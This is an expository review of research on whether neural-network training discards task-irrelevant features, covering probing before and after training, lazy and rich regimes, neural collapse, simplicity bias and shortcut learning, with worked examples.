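Kalburge and Lengyel tested trained networks with probes instead of estimating mutual information. The networks had to estimate a quantity from the noisy activity of two groups of 50 simulated neurons. An ideal summary of that activity would keep only the probability of each possible answer, but a probe could reconstruct the input from the trained hidden layer about as well as from a network that copied its input. A linear readout often could not extract the probabilities accurately, so the networks did not consistently achieve readout compression either.

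These networks had 200 hidden units for 100 inputs, so they had little need to delete anything. Networks that tracked a moving quantity over 40 time steps with only 13 hidden units did lose information, especially about older observations, but they kept more than an ideal method would. The pattern was similar with five units. A tight limit on size therefore makes a network delete some information, but not everything irrelevant. However, all of these tasks were simple, and the researchers did not test image or language networks.

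### Lazy and rich training

Whether training discards an irrelevant feature also depends on how much the hidden layer changes, which in turn depends on the size of the initial weights. Take a linear hidden unit with input weight w and output weight a, and suppose training has to raise their product by 1. If both weights start at 10, each has to rise only to about 10.05, a change of half a percent. If both start at 0.1, each has to grow tenfold, to about 1.005.

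Large initial weights lead to lazy training, in which the network learns mainly by adjusting its output weights. If the initial weights are small, the hidden weights have to grow, which leads to rich training.

Under lazy training, an irrelevant colour should be about as decodable at the end as at the start, because the output weights can cancel its effects without any change to the hidden layer. Under rich training, the weights on shape grow and those on colour generally don't, so colour makes up a shrinking share of the representation, though a precise probe might still decode it. If the colour's strength has a positive mean, the contamination described by Zhang and colleagues can make the weights on colour grow too.

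*Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) reviews an experiment that compared the two regimes. People saw pictures of trees that varied in leafiness and branchiness, and decided whether to plant each one. Whether a tree would grow depended on its leafiness in one garden and its branchiness in the other. Networks learned a simplified version in which a blob could take five horizontal and five vertical positions, and the context determined whether its horizontal or vertical position mattered.

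Lazy networks kept the full five-by-five grid of positions in both contexts. Rich networks squeezed the grid along whichever axis was irrelevant in the current context and placed the two squeezed grids at right angles to each other. Networks with smaller initial weights squeezed the grid more. Scans of the participants' brains showed a grid in early visual areas and a pattern like the rich networks' in parts of the parietal and prefrontal cortex.

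A network can thus suppress a feature in just the contexts where it doesn't matter. But neither axis is strictly task-irrelevant, because each determines the answer in some contexts. The network had to keep both available, which may affect how it handles them. The experiment also measured distances between representations, and a probe might still decode a feature even when those distances are shorter.

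### Degrees of rich training

Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, argue that the division into lazy and rich is too coarse. They treat the representations of all images in a class as a cloud of points. The cloud's radius, R, measures its spread relative to the distance of its centre from the origin, and its dimension, D, is roughly the number of directions in which it spreads. How easily a linear classifier can separate many such clouds is approximately

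(1 + 1/R²) / D

With a radius of 1 and a dimension of 10, this is 0.2. A network can raise it to 0.5 by halving the radius or by reducing the dimension to 4. Both changes reduce variation within the class. Halving the radius makes every difference smaller, while reducing the dimension removes some kinds of difference.

In two-layer networks, moderately rich training reduced both the radius and the dimension of each class's set of activations. Even richer training reduced the dimension further, but the radius rose again. Two networks can therefore both count as rich yet represent variation within a class differently.

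Chou and colleagues also tested how much these networks retain for other tasks. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear probe to the last hidden layer to recognise the 100 other classes in CIFAR-100. The probe was more accurate after moderately rich training than after lazy training, but its accuracy fell sharply in the richest regime, even though the networks still did well on CIFAR-10. So training can make information about other classes easier or harder to read, depending on how rich the training is. This isn't a clean test of irrelevant features, because an edge or texture that helps to recognise a truck may also help to recognise a tractor.

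### Distractors at different depths

A network may also extract irrelevant information in some layers and suppress it in later ones. *An image-computable model of speeded decision-making* (Jaffe, Santiago-Reyes and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a game in which players report the direction of a central bird and ignore the birds around it. The researchers fitted a separate seven-layer network to the answers and response times of each of the 75 players.

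A linear probe for the central bird's direction was 27% accurate in the first layer, close to the 25% expected by chance, and at least 97% accurate by the fourth. Accuracy for the surrounding birds' direction started low, peaked in the middle layers, and then fell but stayed well above chance.

The rise occurs because the early layers hold the directions in a form that a linear probe cannot read, and the middle layers make them readable. The middle layers cannot contain more information about the image than the early ones, because each layer receives all its information about the image from the layer before. In the third layer, the network represented the directions of the central and surrounding birds in largely the same way, so detectors for one bird's direction also respond to the others. This may explain why the network extracted the irrelevant direction at all.

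The surrounding birds are not strictly irrelevant for these networks, because they affect people's mistakes, which the networks had to reproduce. Jaffe and colleagues therefore trained another 75 networks to give the correct direction. These networks also extracted the distracting direction in the middle layers, and it could be decoded from the last two convolutional layers about as well as in the networks fitted to people. However, the surrounding birds did not make their answers less accurate.

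The networks differed more in where they kept the information. Among those fitted to people, how well the surrounding birds' direction could be decoded did not predict how much it reduced accuracy. From the fourth layer onward, the angle between the directions in activation space for the central and surrounding birds did predict this, with fewer extra errors when the angle was closer to 90 degrees. The angles were even closer to 90 degrees in the networks trained on correct answers. This fits readout compression better than deletion, although the evidence is a correlation and the angle did not predict the effect on response times. The study compared layers of trained networks rather than the same layer before and after training, so it does not show how much of the rise and fall came from training.

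### Neural collapse

If any layer discards irrelevant information, it should be the last one before the output. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied this layer as training continued after the network had fitted practically every training example. Across three kinds of image network and seven datasets, the representations of training images in the same class moved towards a single point. The points for different classes became closer to equally far apart, so three classes would form an equilateral triangle. The researchers called this neural collapse.

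Complete collapse would remove all information except the label. When the label is shape, red and blue triangles would have identical representations, and no probe could tell them apart. But training only approaches complete collapse, and the remaining variation can still carry information.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested this by merging the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs and cats with ships. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until the standard measures indicated collapse. Each of the five clusters still contained two smaller ones, which matched the original classes and remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

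The researchers then recovered the original classes without using their labels. They split each cluster in two with an automatic method and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. It identified the original classes of new images with 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The original classes were therefore easy to distinguish, even though the differences between them within each cluster were small compared with the distances between the five clusters.

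Training did not require the network to separate aeroplanes from dogs in its output, but the network did have to recognise both to give them the same label. The result is therefore strong evidence that fitting the labels does not delete all finer distinctions, but weaker evidence about whether training discards a random colour that plays no part in recognising anything. Studies also disagree about how far collapse extends beyond the training images. Yang and colleagues cite one that found it only on training images and another that found it on new images and even new classes.

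### Irrelevant inputs and drift

An irrelevant input can affect the hidden layer even after the network has learned to ignore it. Pashakhanloo (2025), in *Contribution of task-irrelevant stimuli to drift of neural representations*, studied networks that keep training after their performance levels off. These networks' hidden representations can keep changing while performance stays the same, which researchers call representational drift.

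In the simplest network Pashakhanloo analyzed, the weight change from each example is proportional to the product of its relevant and irrelevant parts, so only an example with both kinds of content changes the weights. These changes average to zero, but they don't cancel exactly over any finite stretch of training. Training corrects the errors that affect performance, but a slow rotation of the representation builds up. The output weights can adjust to this rotation without any loss of accuracy.

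For a two-layer linear network trained with SGD and weight decay, the rate of drift is proportional to

(k − 1) × (k + 2 + (n − k)v/2)

where k is the number of relevant directions, n the number of inputs and v the variance of each irrelevant direction, with the relevant ones at variance one. With three relevant directions and no irrelevant ones, the second factor is 5. Adding 100 irrelevant directions with a variance of 0.1 raises it to 10, which doubles the drift.

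The formulas apply to linear networks with small learning rates. In a simulation of a non-linear network trained to output a position on a ring, stronger irrelevant noise also made the representation change faster. Individual hidden units changed which positions they responded to, while the similarities between the representations of different positions stayed stable. A probe fitted at one point in training could therefore fail later, even if a new probe could decode the same feature just as well.

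## Controlled experiments that decode features before and after training

The theories differ on whether training preserves, weakens or strengthens a network's representation of a random colour. Hermann and Lampinen tested this by fitting the same kind of probe to a network's upper layers before and after training. The probes show which features can be decoded and which ones training enhanced or suppressed. Only one of the experiments also tested which features the network used.

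### The images and the probes

One set of images, called Trifeature, contains the coloured and textured shapes described earlier. The other adapts figures by the psychologist David Navon. Each image shows a large letter built from small copies of a different letter, such as an H made of little S's. The large letter counts as the shape and the small one as the texture. This second set has 3,250 images, covering 26 large letters, 25 small letters for each, and five positions.

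Each training set left out three values of every non-target feature. A network learning colours might not see a square, a triangle or a circle until the test, so it had to learn colour in a way that carries over to new shapes. This left 23 letters or seven Trifeature values to choose from, so guessing is right 4.3% of the time for letters and 14.3% for Trifeature.

Hermann and Lampinen used AlexNet and ResNet-50, narrowing AlexNet's last two hidden layers to 95 units each for the letters and 29 each for Trifeature. They tried 36 combinations of learning rate and weight decay for each linear probe and kept the best, so a low score is unlikely to come from a badly fitted probe. They fitted the probes on images in which the features varied independently, even when the network had trained on images in which they were correlated, so that a probe for shape could not succeed by reading colour.

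### What an untrained network already contains

In an untrained AlexNet, probes on the last convolutional layer identified both the large and the small letters with over 60% accuracy. In an untrained ResNet-50, accuracy was about 25% just before the final averaging step. In both networks, colour was the easiest Trifeature property to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

A probe can often undo the mixing that random weights do to the pixels. Suppose two linear units receive the redness r and blueness b of a patch, and their random weights give h₁ = 0.4r + 0.2b and h₂ = −0.1r + 0.5b. Then (0.5h₁ − 0.2h₂)/0.22 equals r, and a linear probe can find this combination. Non-linear units lose some information, but a probe can still use the 9,216 outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The next two layers had at most 95 units each, which probably explains why every feature became less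 decodable there even without training.

### What training changed

Training made the target feature easier to decode in both networks, unless it was already perfectly decodable. Features uncorrelated with the label became harder to decode, but decoding stayed above chance. In AlexNet, these features were easiest to decode in the last convolutional layer and became harder to decode through the next two layers, both before and after training.

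The network's colour information came from the pixels and the random weights. Training on shape removed some of this task-irrelevant information, but colour could still be decoded above chance. Without the untrained baseline, that score might suggest that training had taught the network colour.

Hermann and Lampinen also compared whole representations. They measured how different a network's activations were for every pair of images, then correlated these differences between networks. Trained networks resembled untrained ones more than they resembled networks trained on a different feature, showing that much of the representation survives from the random weights.

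The decoding comparison has a minor flaw because the trained networks received rescaled pixel values and the untrained ones did not. The researchers also fixed the initial weights across experiments, which makes the before-and-after comparison more direct but doesn't show how much the baseline varies between random draws. That variation can matter. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), a study of networks for brain recordings, probe scores from two random draws of the same network differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115.

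### How much other networks inherit

A probe can decode a feature almost as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) describes a network that learned to design molecules. A linear probe for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on the trained network and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could design good molecules, so training had taught it something that the probe did not detect.

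By contrast, features that take several steps to compute may not be decodable before training. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied a transformer that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly to follow a chain of links. In the untrained version, probes for the stops along the chain scored within 0.008 of chance, so any success they had in the trained version was due to training.

Trained and untrained networks also have to be compared layer by layer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) used a probe to detect signs that a small language model, Pythia-70M, had memorised a text. The average effect across layers was 0.188 in an untrained copy, about 58% of the trained model's 0.323. But the untrained effect was largest in the first layer and had vanished by the sixth, whereas the trained effect peaked at 0.643 in the fourth.

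*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for making such comparisons routine. It shows that a probe on a language network with entirely random weights can predict, with better than trivial accuracy, whether film reviews are positive. It also recommends comparisons with partly trained networks and with networks in which only some layers are random, because each addresses a different question about where the information came from.

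### When two features predict the label

Hermann and Lampinen next trained networks on images in which two features were perfectly correlated, so either was enough to predict the label. When colour and shape were correlated, colour was nearly perfectly decodable after training, and shape was much less so. In two of AlexNet's three upper layers, shape was less decodable than before training, although it predicted every label. When shape and texture were correlated, shape was more decodable than texture, and in the last convolutional layer texture was less decodable than before training. In ResNet-50, colour was also more decodable than shape in the first pair, and shape was more decodable than texture in the second.

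In both pairs, training favoured the feature that was more decodable beforehand. Two pairs are too few to establish that this earlier decodability is the cause, since colour is also simpler than shape in other ways.

Gradient starvation can explain why training did not enhance the weaker feature, but not, on its own, why that feature became less decodable, since a weak gradient would leave the relevant weights roughly unchanged. The drop in decodability suggests that training reshaped the layers around the stronger feature, as in rich training.

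In another experiment, one feature predicted the label perfectly and a second matched it in 10% to 90% of images. The second feature's decodability generally stayed at its untrained level or fell below it, by a similar amount over most of this range. It rose slightly only at 90%.

Training may not enhance the second feature even when it carries a fair amount of information about the shape. If each of seven shapes appears in its own colour half the time and in the other six colours equally often the rest of the time, colour supplies about 0.5 of the 2.8 bits needed to identify the shape. If each shape appears in its own colour 90% of the time, colour supplies 2.1 bits. In both cases, colour adds nothing once the shape is known.

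### An easy feature against a more reliable one

To test the effect of a feature's difficulty separately from its reliability, Hermann and Lampinen trained a network on lists of 32 yes/no values. Half of each list contained an easy feature, which a single weighted sum can extract, and the other half contained a hard one, the XOR of two values. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and the easy one matched it between 50% and 100% of the time, depending on the dataset. The network had four hidden layers and trained on 256 examples. To measure how much it used each feature, they tested it on data in which only that feature still predicted the label.

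The XOR feature is 90% reliable, so an ideal classifier would follow it over the easy feature whenever the easy feature is less reliable than that. For example, if the easy feature is 80% reliable and the two conflict, the odds are 9 to 1 for XOR's answer based on the XOR feature and 4 to 1 against it based on the easy feature. Together, these make XOR's answer 2.25 times as likely to be right as the other answer. Yet at 80%, the networks relied more on the easy feature.

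The small training set may be part of the reason, and more examples might have changed the result. By Marty and colleagues' calculation, XOR saves 0.25 bits per label compared with the easy feature, or about 65 bits over 256 examples. Specifying which two of the 32 inputs to combine takes only about 9 bits, so the network should favor XOR if only the length of the rule's description matters. But a rule can be short to describe and still hard for a network to learn, as with Paren's parity functions.

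Probes could reliably decode the hard feature (XOR) from the last hidden layer only when the network used it. Non-linear probes fitted to 2,048 examples did little better than linear ones, so the network was probably not storing XOR in a form that linear probes miss.

The easy feature was decodable even when it did not predict the label. A probe could also recover a single input value with about 80% accuracy from a half of the list that was unrelated to the label. But these results are weak evidence that training taught the network anything irrelevant, because the easy feature could already be decoded with about 75% accuracy before training.

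When the easy feature was 65% reliable, its decodability and its effect on the output rose early in training. Both then fell as the network learned XOR, but stayed above chance. This timing resembles that in the linear model of shortcuts.

### Equally needed features, unequal shares

In all these experiments, the features competed to predict a single label. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) removed the competition by giving each feature its own output. In the basic experiment, a network received a list of 0s and 1s. It was trained to match one of these values with its first output and to indicate with its second whether an odd number of four other values were 1. The remaining values were random noise. The network learned both tasks perfectly, so it needed both features equally.

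The researchers measured a feature's strength as the share of the variance in the activations that its value explains. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the last hidden layer of such a network, the easy feature explains over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%.

A network can have such an imbalance without favouring either output. Let the easy feature e and the hard feature h each be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the hidden layer be (3e, h). The easy feature accounts for 9/10 of the hidden layer's variance and the hard one for 1/10. Output weights of 1/3 and 1 recover both features perfectly, and so can a linear probe.

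Part of the imbalance comes from the order of learning. Networks learn the easy feature first, and its share keeps growing long after they have learned it. When the researchers trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

Another reason is that there are more ways to compute a hard feature. These two small networks both compute XOR:

| Inputs | XOR | Units for "both" and "at least one" | Units for "only the first" and "only the second" |
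|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

The first network represents (0, 1) and (1, 0) identically, and the second does the same with (0, 0) and (1, 1). So the information a network discards depends on how it solves the task, not just on the task. In both networks, some of the activity used to compute XOR doesn't track the value of XOR, so a measure based on that value doesn't count it. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the activity that depended on the hard feature's four inputs, and trained on that feature first, the gap disappeared.

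Factors other than complexity also affect how much of the representation a feature takes up. Features present in 10% of examples took up less than equally difficult ones present in 50%. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output sequence took up more of the representation in layers near the output, as did features with more possible answers.

The direction of the bias can also change. When image networks were trained to output colour, texture and shape, ordinary convolutional networks represented colour most strongly. ResNets also learned colour first, but they came to represent shape most strongly. In the networks for yes/no inputs, some optimisers produced a bias towards the hard feature by the end of training when the researchers used dropout, which switches off random units during training.

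### Strength and importance

A feature's share of the variance is therefore not a reliable measure of its importance. Researchers often simplify a representation by keeping only the directions with the most variance. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only the top two directions, the network still answered every easy question correctly but did no better than chance on the hard ones.

An intervention confirmed that the weakly represented feature affected the network's answers. The researchers took the difference between the activations expected with and without a feature, and added a multiple of it to the hidden layer. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every test example without changing its other answer. The hard feature needed a smaller change, just as reversing h in the example (3e, h) takes a change of 2 while reversing e takes a change of 6.

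Comparisons between networks can mislead for the same reason. Two networks that each computed two hard features could look less similar to each other than to a network that computed only easy features. A researcher who relied on similarity alone could conclude that the first two networks were doing different things.

A feature can also weaken while remaining easy to decode. *IRIS* (2026) studied how vision transformers represent the orientation of lines. In some layers, orientation no longer dominated the similarities between images, but a linear probe still recovered over 95% of the variation in orientation.

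Training may strengthen some signals that a network doesn't need. When Lampinen and colleagues examined one network unit by unit, many units also responded to other inputs or to combinations of the relevant ones, and these responses grew during training. They suggest chance correlations in the training data or the dynamics of learning as causes. Contamination is another possibility, because inputs of 0 or 1 have a positive mean. But the analysis did not adjust for the growth of each unit's activity, so the irrelevant signals may not have grown as a share of the total.

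### Evidence that variation helps

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, report what looks like the opposite of suppression. They trained ResNets on computer-generated images of single objects against random backgrounds. The networks learned to estimate spatial properties such as the object's distance, some from images of one object category and others from images of many. Category was more decodable from the middle layers of the networks trained on many categories, although they were not trained to classify objects.

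Likewise, networks trained on objects in varied positions represented position better in their middle layers than networks trained with less variation. But when the task was to name the object's category, more variation made position less decodable in the last two layers. This fits Hermann and Lampinen's results, which came from upper layers.

Xie and colleagues compared two trained networks, one of which was trained on data with little of the variation that the probe tested, so a difference between them doesn't show that training enhanced the feature relative to random weights. Category may also be useful for estimating distance, because a small object nearby can look as large as a big one far away.

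In *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process*, Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues (2024) found that networks trained only to classify objects also represented other properties that linear probes could decode. On one set of computer-generated shapes, linear predictions of an object's size had a correlation of 0.21 with its true size when made from the pixels and 0.99 when made from a trained ResNet-18. For the object's angle, the correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.93. An untrained ResNet-18 might also produce some of this increase.

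Reizinger and colleagues also proved that, under certain assumptions, a classifier's representation linearly encodes all the underlying properties of its inputs. They assumed that each class clusters around its own point in the space of those properties, and that these points are well spread out. The properties then help predict the class, so the theorem does not cover strictly task-irrelevant features.

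### How far the results extend

Hermann and Lampinen's image sets were small and artificial, with a few thousand training images and three features at most. Natural images contain many more features, and a network may need some of them to recognise the target. The image experiments also used only linear probes, so some of the information that seemed suppressed may have become harder to decode rather than been lost. AlexNet's narrow final layers may also have increased the suppression, and the researchers left the effect of width for later work.

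Both architectures are also more than ten years old. *SynCo* (2026) reuses the Trifeature images to test how networks combine two inputs, rather than to compare decodability before and after training. Lampinen and colleagues' experiments include transformers and show that these, too, can represent equally needed features with unequal strength. But the experiments don't establish whether training a transformer suppresses a feature that it never has to output.

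## Controlled experiments that test which feature the output follows

A probe may find information about shape in a network whose answers depend entirely on colour. To find out which feature the answers depend on, experimenters usually train a network on data where two features point to the same answer, then test it on data where they point to different answers.

If every triangle in the training set is red and every square is blue, researchers can test which feature a network follows by showing it a blue triangle. A network that follows shape answers "triangle", and one that follows colour answers "square". The other common test, which Marty and colleagues used, shuffles a feature among the test images and measures how much accuracy falls.

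A feature can affect a network's score without ever changing its answer. Suppose a network answers "triangle" when the score 2c + s is positive, where c is +1 for red and −1 for blue, and s is +1 for triangles and −1 for squares. This network follows colour in every conflict, and scrambling shape never changes its answer. But shape still affects the score, which is 3 for a red triangle and 1 for a red square. To show that a feature has no influence, experimenters therefore have to compare scores as well as answers.

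A conflict test also requires both features to predict a label, so researchers can't use one to test a colour that predicts nothing. Scrambling works for any feature, but researchers have mostly used it on features that predict the label.

### Slabs, digits and photographs

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues built datasets in which every feature predicts the label perfectly, but some features need a more complicated rule than others. In a linear feature, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so one threshold separates them. In a slab feature, the classes alternate across separate ranges of values, called slabs. With three slabs, the negative examples lie in the middle slab and the positive ones in the outer two, so separating them takes two thresholds. Five slabs take four thresholds, and seven take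 six.

In one dataset, each example had one linear feature and 49 five-slab features. The researchers rotated the data at random, so each number the network received was a mixture of all the features. After training, they scrambled either the simplest feature or all the others, and measured how well the network's scores still ranked positive examples above negative ones. A perfect ranking gets 1 and a random one gets 0.5. For networks with 2,000 hidden units, the results were:

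| Simplest feature | Other features | Simplest scrambled | All others scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 49 five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Linear | 249 five-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab | 49 seven-slab | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| Five-slab | 249 seven-slab | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The 0.50s are the more informative numbers because they show that the networks separated the classes no better than chance once the simplest feature was scrambled. With the score 2c + s, a triangle would still outscore a square three times in four after colour was scrambled, because shape would still contribute. Scrambling the complex features also left the distribution of scores almost unchanged, so those features weren't making the networks more confident either. The networks were able to learn the slabs, since they reached 100% accuracy with the same number of examples when the researchers removed the simplest feature.

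Shah and colleagues took these results as evidence of the extreme form of simplicity bias described earlier. They also proved that a version of this bias occurs in a network with one hidden layer.

They then tested for the same effect with images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph from CIFAR-10. Images in one class showed a 0 above a car, and images in the other showed a 1 above a truck. Four standard image networks, including ResNet-50, reached 100% accuracy. Scrambling the photographs had no effect on the networks' output scores, while scrambling the digits shuffled the scores between the classes. GoogLeNet, one of the four, could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

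The researchers also searched for a single small change that would alter a network's answers when added to any input. In the joined images and both kinds of slab data, more than 99% of the change they found fell on the simplest feature, which supports the scrambling results.

In all these datasets, a network that uses only the simplest feature loses no accuracy on data similar to its training data. To test whether networks would ignore complex features even when doing so lowered their accuracy, the researchers made the linear feature uninformative in 10% of examples. A network using only that feature could then reach at most 95% accuracy, while one using any of the seven-slab features could still reach 100%.

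Six networks of different sizes scored between 94.0% and 94.9% on new examples. Scrambling all the slabs barely changed their accuracy, while scrambling the linear feature reduced it to chance. Accuracy on the training examples was higher, between 98.4% and 99.9%, so the networks had fitted most of the examples whose labels the linear feature did not determine, but in a way that didn't generalise. This looks like the memorisation that Puli and colleagues found in linear classifiers.

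This is stronger evidence of a harmful bias than the other experiments provide, though it doesn't contradict the description-length account. The linear feature leaves one label in ten undetermined, so a slab rule would save only 0.1 bits per label. With a training set of this size, the total saving may have been less than the number of bits needed to learn the rule.

### How far the datasets stand for natural ones

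The published reviews of *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* were mostly favourable, but several reviewers thought the claims too broad. One objected that researchers can always construct a dataset on which a method that prefers simple rules will fail, and thought the joined images were not enough to show that real data are like that. Another suggested that cross-entropy loss might cause the bias, since other work had found that networks trained with a modified loss learned more than the simplest solution. The researchers agreed to acknowledge that their results concerned specific, constructed datasets.

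*Learning an Invertible Output Mapping Can Mitigate Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2022) gives a natural example with the same structure, a training set in which all the swans are white and all the bears are black. But features in natural data are rarely so easy to separate. Marty and colleagues acknowledge, as a limitation of their own experiments, that real tasks usually have several interacting features that are each partly predictive, so a network may blend them instead of relying on one.

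A preference for simple functions also seems to suit ordinary image tasks. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to find the activation function that worked best in a network's hidden units. On image classification, it found functions almost identical to ReLU and a close relative, both of which favour simple solutions. On tasks with shortcuts, activation functions that favoured more complex solutions did better.

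Conflict tests on more natural images are harder to interpret because changing one feature alone is difficult. In a well-known test, researchers gave the outline of one object the texture of another and found that image networks usually named the object the texture came from. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the texture covered the background as well as the object, which may have skewed the result towards texture. They also argue that a network can follow a feature in a conflict test because it is conspicuous, even if the network depends on it little in ordinary images.

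They therefore removed one kind of information at a time. A standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed away texture, and 83% when they cut the image into a three-by-three grid and shuffled the pieces. With a six-by-six grid, which breaks up small shapes too, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with newer methods kept 62%. Shuffling small pieces also creates many artificial edges, so some of the drop may come from how unusual the images look. Still, the removal test gave a different impression of this kind of network than the conflict test did.

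*UNMASK* (2026) tested whether two language networks, BERT and RoBERTa, rely on shortcuts in a widely used collection of sentence pairs. The task is to judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, and in the training data the answer is more often "yes" when the two sentences share many words. Interventions on this overlap lowered the probability that the networks gave to "yes" by 11 to 15 percentage points on average. Removing shared words can also change what a sentence means, so part of this drop may be a correct response to the new meaning. Even if the whole drop is due to the shortcut, it shows only partial reliance on a simple feature, well short of the total reliance in the slab experiments.

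### Varying availability and predictivity separately

In the slab experiments, the simplest feature was never much less predictive than the others. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues separated a feature's predictivity from its availability in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, and compared trained networks with the best possible classifier.

Each example in their data has a core feature, z_c, and a shortcut, z_s. Both are drawn from bell curves with variance one, centred on +μ for one class and −μ for the other. A larger μ makes the feature more predictive: its sign matches the label 90% of the time if μ is 1.28, and 85% if μ is 1.04. The network receives a list of 100 numbers,

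x = α_c z_c w_c + α_s z_s w_s

where w_c and w_s are random directions of length one. The multipliers α set the availability. Doubling α_s makes the shortcut twice as large in the input but adds no information, because a classifier can simply halve the weight it gives to that direction.

The comparison with the best possible, or Bayes-optimal, classifier is necessary because some use of the shortcut may be justified. In the experiments, the two features had a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so the optimal weights are proportional to μ_c − 0.6μ_s for the core feature and μ_s − 0.6μ_c for the shortcut. If the core feature is 90% predictive and the shortcut 85%, the shortcut should get about 0.4 times the weight of the core feature. If the shortcut is only 78% predictive, it should get no weight. Below that, its weight should be negative, as for a suppressor variable, even if it still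 predicts the label better than chance.

The researchers measured reliance by testing each classifier on an even grid of values of the two features. The score runs from −1, if the answers follow only the core feature, to +1, if they follow only the shortcut. The two features conflict, meaning they indicate different classes, on half of the grid. For an ordinary classifier, the score equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of conflicts in which the answer follows the shortcut. In the 90% and 85% case, the optimal classifier follows the shortcut in about 16% of conflicts, those where the shortcut is strong and the core feature is weak, so its score is −0.67. The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's score.

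The main network had eight layers of ReLU units and trained on 3,200 examples. When the core and shortcut features were both 90% predictive, the network relied more on whichever was more available. When the shortcut was available enough, the network could rely more on it even though the core feature was more predictive. Deeper networks had a larger bias.

Non-linear units also increased the bias. Linear networks had relatively little bias on the same data, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units was enough to produce a clear one. The more available feature did have a lasting advantage in the linear model discussed earlier, but that model used cross-entropy, which keeps pushing the weights upward for as long as training continues. With squared-error loss and noisy features, a linear network that trains for long enough will reach the single best set of weights, whatever the size of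 the inputs.

For very wide ReLU networks under lazy training, the researchers derived an approximate rule that the output is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product αμ. Under this rule, the output becomes more sensitive to a shortcut that is 85% predictive than to a core feature that is 90% predictive once the shortcut is more than 1.24 times as large in the input. But the difference in sensitivity appears only in a ninth-order term, so the derivation gives the direction of the bias without showing that the bias is large.

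The same pattern appeared in images. In one test, the colour of a circle was the shortcut and the colour of a square was the core feature. A ResNet-18 relied more on the circle as it got bigger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network could rely more on the circle even when it was less predictive. This may help explain why image networks often rely on backgrounds, which usually cover more pixels than the object.

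The researchers tested this on Waterbirds, a set of images made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land and water backgrounds. They kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how often the background matched the label. As the background matched more often, networks became more accurate on images where bird and background agreed and less accurate on images where they conflicted. This gap grew much faster than it would for the optimal classifier. Accuracy on the conflicting images improved when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or turned the background grey. These changes reduced the background's availability without altering how often it matched the label.

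The gap between the networks and the optimal classifier is harder to interpret here than in the artificial data. The optimal classifier is given the true type of bird in each image, whereas a network has to learn to recognise the birds from about 1,200 training photographs. If it gets only 80% of them right, relying on a background that matches the label 90% of the time can improve its accuracy. The changes to the background are better evidence, because they show that availability affects the output even when predictivity stays the same.

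### Contests between text features

Language models already have many features in their activations when they are fine-tuned, or trained further on a new task, so which features they use may depend on earlier training. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes earlier work showing that a feature's influence on a fine-tuned model can be predicted from how easily a probe can extract the feature before fine-tuning and how much evidence the fine-tuning data give for it.

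A larger experiment from 2026 used 37 features of text, such as language, emotional tone, the use of capitals, and whether a passage contained a lie. For each pair of features, the researchers trained a classifier on passages where the two always went together, then tested it on passages where they conflicted. For example, after training to separate Spanish code from English prose, the classifier sorted Spanish prose and English code by language. The researchers could build suitable passages for 663 of the 666 pairs, and they tested each pair in both combinations (Spanish with code, then Spanish with prose), for a total of 1,326 tests. Most of the experiments used Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model.

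The researchers measured each result in log-odds, averaged over the two kinds of conflicting passage. They then tried to give each feature a single strength score so that the difference between two features' scores would predict the result, much as chess ratings do. If language had a strength of 6 and code had 2, the predicted log-odds would be 4, or odds of about 55 to 1 in favour of language.

To test the scores, they left out one pair at a time, recalculated the strengths from the other pairs and predicted which feature would win the missing one. The predictions were correct for 92.4% of pairs when they fine-tuned the whole model, and for 96.5% when they froze the model and trained only a linear probe on its activations. Unlike the probes in the decoding experiments, these probes tested which feature the output followed after training on passages where the features were perfectly correlated.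 A feature could therefore lose the contest and still be decodable.

The probe results have a simple explanation. Suppose language shifts the average activations by a vector a in one direction for Spanish and the other for English, and code shifts them by b or −b. Spanish code is then at a + b and English prose at −a − b, apart from a common starting point, so the probe looks along the direction a + b. Spanish prose is at a − b, and its score is

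(a + b) · (a − b) = |a|² − |b|²

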